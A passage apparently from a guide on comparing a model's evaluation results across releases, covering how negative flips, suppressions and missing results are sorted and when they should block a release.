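6. Sort each group by severity. If the report is too long, shorten the last groups first and give the totals.

If the old version is no longer available, a failure on an added item belongs directly after the confirmed negative flips, with a note that nobody knows whether the update caused it.

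The team applies suppressions late in the procedure so that they can't hide a flip, a missing result or a known failure that has become worse. As a result, it still gets some alerts it had hoped to avoid. A suppressed item that the model fails half the time will still appear as a negative flip in about a quarter of reports. With 20 such items, the team would see about five extra entries per report. It could avoid most of them by running those items several times in every evaluation and comparing failure rates instead of single results.

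A confirmed severe flip blocks the release even if the overall test shows no decline. A significant decline in the overall score should also block it, even if every flip is mild. The release should wait if too many items have no result, because any of them could be a severe failure.

A team could test the whole design on its own past releases by applying the rules to the logs from before each release, then checking where the report would have placed problems that users or outside testers found later. Finding a serious problem among the "unchanged" failures would suggest that the sorting rules are faulty. If a serious problem appeared nowhere in the logs, the team would need a new test to detect it.
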